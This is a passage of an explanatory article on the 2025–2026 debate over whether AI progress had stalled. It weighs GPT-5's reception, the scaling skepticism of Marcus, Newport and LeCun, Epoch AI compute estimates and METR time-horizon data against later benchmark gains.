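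That November, researchers at Cognizant had a language-model system solve a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They split the puzzle into single moves and had copies of the model vote on each. This result makes it hard to argue that there is a fixed limit on the length of such tasks these systems can complete. However, the system relied heavily on ordinary software, as Marcus would expect.

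### A survey and its headlines

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field in March 2025. In its survey of researchers, 76% of the 475 respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would lead to AGI.

The question was about the limits claim, not about whether AI was still improving or whether companies would earn back their spending. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether "current AI approaches" included reasoning models, which were then a few months old. Someone who expected o3's successors to keep improving rapidly could have answered "unlikely" without contradiction.

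New Scientist's headline, "AI scientists are sceptical that modern models will lead to AGI", was close to the question but left out scaling. Futurism's headline, "Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End", was a version of the cost claim, which the researchers had not made.

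## Did GPT-5 and its successors show that progress had stalled?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and the claim that AI had hit a wall returned within days. Altman had led people to expect another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and at the launch he compared GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Two days later, Marcus wrote in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* that many people had sincerely expected AGI.

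### A bad launch

Some of the disappointment had little to do with the model's abilities. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, and by Newport's count more than 4,000 people signed a petition to get GPT-4o back. Marcus pointed out in *GPT-5 hot take* that at least two graphs in the launch presentation had bars that didn't match their numbers.

The name GPT-5 also covered several models, and software called a router chose which one answered each question. Willison (2025) quoted Ethan Mollick's complaint that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, perhaps within one conversation. GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models, at its highest reasoning setting, but below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. Two people who tried GPT-5 could therefore reach opposite conclusions about it.

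Marcus used GPT-5 for about an hour, found that it got several of his first questions right, and called it "not a terrible model". He mainly complained that it was barely better than Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, whereas people had seen GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical advances.

### Newport's explanation

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, offered an explanation in The New Yorker that August. In his summary of the article, he attributed the leaps of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to larger pretraining runs. After GPT-4, he wrote, AI companies realized that the approach was "no longer as effective as it once was", and in the fall of 2024 they turned to post-training. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Marcus's *OpenAI’s Waterloo?* reproduced a passage in which Newport added that no amount of tweaking would turn a Camry into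 a Ferrari.

A souped-up Camry is still limited by its basic design, and Newport's comparison depends on post-training having a similar limit, which nobody had established. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to raise one model's score on a mathematics contest fivefold. Newport's better argument was that such gains might not carry over to ordinary work. He quoted Marcus, who said he didn't hear many companies describe the models of 2025 as much more useful than those of 2024.

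Newport made stronger claims on NPR on August 23. According to the transcript in WUSF's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025), he said that making models smarter simply by making them bigger "has stopped working across the board". In his summary he had said only that it worked less well. He also said that a 2020 paper had led the industry to expect a "very steep curve", and that progress "fell off that curve" sometime after GPT-4.

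Newport appears to mean the paper by Kaplan and colleagues, but its curve is shallow. Like Marcus before him, he gave no measured loss to show that any model had done worse than the curve predicted.

He also made the claims about progress and cost in the interview. He saw no way for unemployment to reach, in the near future, the 20% that Amodei had warned about, and thought the slowdown was good news for people worried about the next five years. He called it "almost a crisis moment for AI companies", which needed very lucrative products to justify their spending. The host, Scott Detrow, had opened the segment by mentioning a dip in technology stocks and an MIT report on AI in the workplace, which headlines had summarized as 95% of companies' AI pilots failing.

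The next day, Fortune (2025) similarly listed disappointment with GPT-5 among the warning signs of an AI bubble. It also cited data center investment, which had contributed as much to economic growth in the first half of the year as consumer spending had.

### The other headlines of August

New Scientist's headline was "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", and the Financial Times asked, "Is AI hitting a wall?" The Financial Times article covered findings from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that tests AI agents. The project's *Press Coverage* also lists a Wired article from the same month, headlined "Developers Say GPT-5 Is a Mixed Bag". Kapoor gave the Financial Times a similarly mixed assessment of GPT-5, saying it was in the middle of the range on many tasks, but cheap and fast.

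The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, answered the Financial Times point by point. He agreed that OpenAI had botched the launch and that GPT-5 was only a modest advance on o3. But he didn't think a botched launch or a shift toward profitable products showed that AI had stopped improving. The newspaper had quoted Altman saying that chatbots were "not going to get much better". Mowshowitz took this to mean that chatbots had little room left to improve at casual conversation, since Altman had also said that AI models were "still getting better at a rapid rate".

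The Financial Times cut another quotation short. It reported Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher, as saying it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on "abstract ideas like AGI", but omitted his next sentence, in which he said the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly". The newspaper restored the sentence after he complained on X. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, by Garrison Lovely, criticized the newspaper for making the change without a correction notice. Mowshowitz gave it credit for the fix but noted that most readers would have seen the misleading version.

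The story also reached Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that people there who barely used AI were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Lovely suggested that the story was affecting policy, and pointed to the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. Mowshowitz shared his worry but thought the administration had already decided on its policy and was using GPT-5 as "the latest talking point". Neither gave evidence that the launch had changed a decision.

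### Marcus in The New York Times

On September 3 The New York Times published an essay by Marcus headlined "The Fever Dream of Imminent Superintelligence Is Finally Breaking". In the passages that Mind Matters' *Flash!: Bigger computers do not just start acting like minds* (2025) reproduces, he argued that technology leaders had put far too much faith in scaling, and that language models would keep having trouble with truth, hallucinations and reasoning. This is the limits claim, in much the same terms as in 2022.

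Marcus had already explained in August what he meant by a wall: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." That agrees with his 2022 tweets, in which he said that compositionality was the wall. Before the launch, he had published a set of expectations for GPT-5, copied almost word for word from a Christmas Day 2022 post about GPT-4.

His reuse of the essay shows that he was consistent, and also that his predictions depended little on the speed of progress. He thought the same text suited both GPT-4, which he agrees was vastly better than GPT-3, and GPT-5, which he considered one more incremental step.

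Marcus gave three kinds of evidence after the launch, and they are not equally strong:

- **GPT-5 itself.** He wrote that its disappointing performance should make it "enormously clear" that pure scaling would not lead to AGI. This works only if GPT-5 was an example of pure scaling, and it probably wasn't.
- **Grok 4 and Llama 4.** In August he wrote that these models had "also underwhelmed". But he had also pointed out that Grok 4 beat GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, which makes it an odd example of stagnation. Llama 4 is a better one, because Meta's largest version used a great deal of compute without clearly beating its rivals.
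- **A study from Arizona State University.** Its abstract described step-by-step reasoning in language models as "a brittle mirage" that vanishes outside the range of their training. This bears directly on the limits claim, however well or badly people received GPT-5.

Marcus enjoyed the change in coverage. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?* he listed sympathetic articles from CNN, Futurism, The New Yorker and The Wall Street Journal, and wrote that he had gone from villain to hero. He sensibly cautioned that skeptical coverage is different from a change in investors' opinion large enough to deflate a bubble.

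Some of these articles relied on evidence from before GPT-5. Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* cited Bill Gates's 2023 remark and the March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers. It also reported that the researchers thought current methods were "very unlikely" to produce AGI, but the 76% majority included those who answered "unlikely" as well as those who answered "very unlikely".

Mind Matters changed Marcus's argument in another way. Its headline suggests that computers will not become minds just by getting bigger, and the article defines scaling as making computers "bigger and faster", with no mention of data. But Marcus had written in August that AGI would come eventually, "maybe in the next decade".

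### Better evidence about a model, worse evidence about pretraining

Readers could check what Newport and Marcus wrote about GPT-5 in August 2025 because the model was public. The reports of November 2024 were harder to check, since they relied on anonymous sources describing models that nobody outside the companies could use.

The older evidence, however, was more relevant to the pretraining claim. Orion came from a larger pretraining run, and its testers were describing what that run had achieved. GPT-5 probably did not involve a larger run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts are uncertain.

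Epoch explains that, until recently, developers put about 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million.

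Epoch roughly estimates that the new techniques also let a developer match an older model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In the example, $22 million of pretraining would then achieve the same result as $202 million. OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but doing so would have taken more experiments, data and time. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023.

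Altman gave a similar reason in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes. He said OpenAI could have built "another giant model" but, being short of chips, would have disappointed many of the people who wanted to use it. The company instead chose to make a smart model that was cheaper to run.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in pretraining to continue that pattern, but it fell short. Transformer wrote that the reversal "seemed to suggest the headlines were correct — scaling is dead".

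The choice is weak evidence for the pretraining claim. It shows that OpenAI expected an extra dollar to achieve more in post-training than in pretraining. But that would be true even if pretraining still followed the 2020 curve exactly, because post-training had come to offer such large gains for the money.

Epoch also reported that most of the leading models in the years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. This weakens Newport's account, in which companies kept enlarging their models during those years and got less for it. On the 2020 curve, three times the compute cuts the loss by only about 5%, so nobody should have expected a large improvement from pretraining. GPT-4.5 and the largest Llama 4 model are better tests because they were bigger, and both disappointed people. But neither OpenAI nor Meta had shown whether its model's loss was higher than the curve predicts.

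Epoch's estimate counts only the final training run, but OpenAI's total spending on compute for research probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It is also unclear how to count the compute used for a large model that writes training data for a smaller one, a problem that had already confused accounts of Claude 3.5 Opus.

### How far GPT-5 was from GPT-4

Whether GPT-5 was a big step depends on the model people compare it with. Lovely believed most critics were comparing it with rivals only weeks or months old, while they remembered GPT-4 as an advance on much older technology. He wrote that if OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to o3 in December 2024, that model "probably would have seemed more worthy of the name".

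To support its headline, New Scientist had written that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When Lovely asked which benchmarks, the magazine's reporter Alex Wilkins mentioned two. On MMLU, the score had risen from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4, and then by a few more points with GPT-5. On HumanEval, a coding test, it had risen from 0% to 67% and then to 93.4%.

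A model that already scores 86% cannot gain another 42 points. Counting mistakes gives a fairer comparison near the top of the scale. On HumanEval, GPT-4 eliminated two-thirds of GPT-3's failures, and GPT-5 eliminated four-fifths of GPT-4's. By that measure the second step was the larger one. Lovely also cited SWE-bench Verified, a harder coding test, on which GPT-4 Turbo had solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. (OpenAI said in February 2026 that this test had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training, so its exact figures deserve caution.)

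METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, uses a measure with no fixed top score. Its researchers collect software tasks and record or estimate how long each takes a human expert. They then calculate the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works.

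In January, METR (2026) published estimated horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 121 minutes for o3. The uncertainty is large, with ranges of 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 74 to 201 for o3. On METR's older set of tasks, the estimates were 138 minutes for GPT-5 and 94 for o3. METR corrected its calculations in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

GPT-5's gain of about 77% over o3 was almost exactly on METR's trend. METR found that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which implies a gain of about 80% in the sixteen weeks between the two releases. The gain seems modest beside the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it came in a short time. METR used these same models to calculate the trend, so some agreement is expected, but GPT-5 clearly did not fall far below it.

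Lovely used the older figures to compare whole generations. The horizon was 9 seconds for GPT-3, about 5 minutes for GPT-4, and 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, increases of about 33-fold and then 27-fold. He thought this might be a relative slowdown, but the second increase also took less time, 29 months rather than 34. The horizon doubled about every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so by this measure progress was slightly faster.

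None of this shows that GPT-5 was proportionately more useful at work. Lovely himself cited two METR experiments that point the other way. One suggested that AI tools can slow programmers down while they believe they are working faster. The other found that code that passes automatic tests may still need a lot of work before it is usable. Those findings support Newport's practical argument better than anything about GPT-5's launch does.

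### Sutskever's interview and its correction

In November 2025, a year after Reuters had reported his view that pretraining had plateaued, Sutskever gave a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the period from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and the period from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with another age of research to follow. (He had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling, so these periods are best taken as loose labels.)

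On November 26, The Decoder (2025) reported Sutskever's interview as a call to return to fundamental research instead of building ever-larger models. Two days later, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder added this in an update at the top of its article and said he had walked back his comments about the end of scaling.

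With the clarification, Sutskever was making the limits claim but rejecting the progress claim. He still had the commercial interest that others had noticed in 2024, because his company is betting on new research. But his assurance that scaling would keep working helped his richer competitors, so it is more credible than the rest of what he said. The update also included a distinction missing from The Decoder's November 2024 headline, "LLM scaling hits a wall".

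### "Scale Is All You Need"

NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, met soon afterward. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, Marcus wrote that more and more major figures in the field had realized scaling would not be enough for AGI, and he cited the serious concerns in Richard Sutton's keynote. "I said it would never work," he wrote. "It didn't." He called for work on neurosymbolic AI, causality and world models, which are a system's internal representations of how its surroundings behave.

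Most of the researchers in the March survey already doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, so the conference was more a sign of continued agreement than a discovery. The slogan Marcus attacked, that scaling is sufficient for general intelligence, is also an easy target. People can reject it and still expect rapid progress from combining scaling with other methods, as every leading company was doing by then.

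He also cited studies by MIT, McKinsey and others in which most companies saw little financial return from AI. These studies support the claim about cost, at least for the companies buying AI, but a company can fail to profit from a good tool because it hasn't yet learned to use it.

Programmers were meanwhile reporting progress that Newport's account had not led readers to expect. In January 2026, Willison wrote that the recent models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point. He thought they were only incrementally better than earlier models but had crossed an "invisible capability line" that opened up many harder coding problems.

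For example, if a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the whole job without an error 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. A gain of four points on a test of single steps would therefore turn an unreliable tool into a fairly reliable one for the user. Newport had told NPR that language models were not reliable enough to control software for businesses. The weakness was real, but he was wrong if he took incremental gains to mean that it would last.

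### Scores after GPT-5

Models released after GPT-5 scored much higher than it did on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. If AI progress had stalled in August 2025, they should have scored about the same.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August) | 166 or 167, depending on the edition (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
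| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 3.0% (May) | 92.5% (July) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 214 minutes (GPT-5, August) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, May) |

Epoch put GPT-4 at about 126 on the same index, so the best score rose by roughly 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Each measure leaves a lot out. A single index hides uneven abilities. GPT-6 Astra, for example, leads on mathematics but not on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a system can work out the rule behind a new puzzle, not whether it tells the truth or can run an office. METR uses only software tasks and has said that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its present set. When it introduced that set, it had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the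 rest.

The scores are strong evidence against the claim that progress had stalled. They have little bearing on the pretraining claim, because they do not separate the effect of larger pretraining runs from that of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better tools. They also cannot show whether language models will ever reason reliably enough to count as AGI, and they do not measure profits.

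### What the skeptics claimed next

The best-known skeptics could keep their main arguments when the scores rose, because few of those arguments depended on progress having stopped.

| Person and date | Claim | Change from earlier views |
|---|---|---|
| Newport, August 2025 | Pretraining, progress and cost | Stronger on the radio than in writing |
| Marcus, August to December 2025 | Limits | The same as in 2022, with less about diminishing returns |
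| Marcus, June 2026 | Cost | The same as in November 2024, with new evidence |
| Marcus, September 2026 | Limits | None |
| LeCun, September 2026 | Limits, for language models | None since the 2024 reports |

Of the three, Newport made the claims most open to challenge. He had said that bigger models no longer became much smarter and that there was no near-term route to widespread automation. The scores count against his claim about progress, but his doubts about employment cover the period to 2030.

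When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Marcus disputed that it was AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported. This was consistent with his long-held view that models could improve greatly and still fall short, but his emphasis had changed. In late 2024 he had declared that diminishing returns were confirmed and written that the scaling laws no longer held. After GPT-5 he wrote mostly about whether scaling alone could produce AGI, and rising scores do little to weaken his position on that question.

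LeCun was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence that same month, according to the French magazine Alliancy. Marcus disputes how long LeCun has held this view. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, he counted LeCun among the people who had mocked his criticism of language models and only "eventually" saw the limits for themselves.

Meanwhile, the word "wall" had come to refer to a financial limit. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026), which reported on an essay Marcus had written for the Financial Times in June, began by saying that the race to amass computing power "will eventually hit a wall". In the essay, Marcus repeated his 2024 argument about price wars and high costs, and compared AI companies to airlines, which also depend on equipment that other companies make.

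He also rejected a comparison with the railroads, which remained useful after their investors had lost their money. Chips lose value as better ones appear, and more efficient AI might make many of them unnecessary. He warned that governments might end up bailing out the companies. The largest technology companies were on course to spend more than $700 billion on data centers and other infrastructure in 2026.

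This argument does not depend on progress slowing down, and fast progress strengthens part of it because chips and models become obsolete sooner. OpenAI's growing losses fit the airline comparison well, but Anthropic's high gross margin does not. Marcus accepted that a reliable and efficient form of AI "might well be worth the investments", so he was objecting to betting so much on the present kind.
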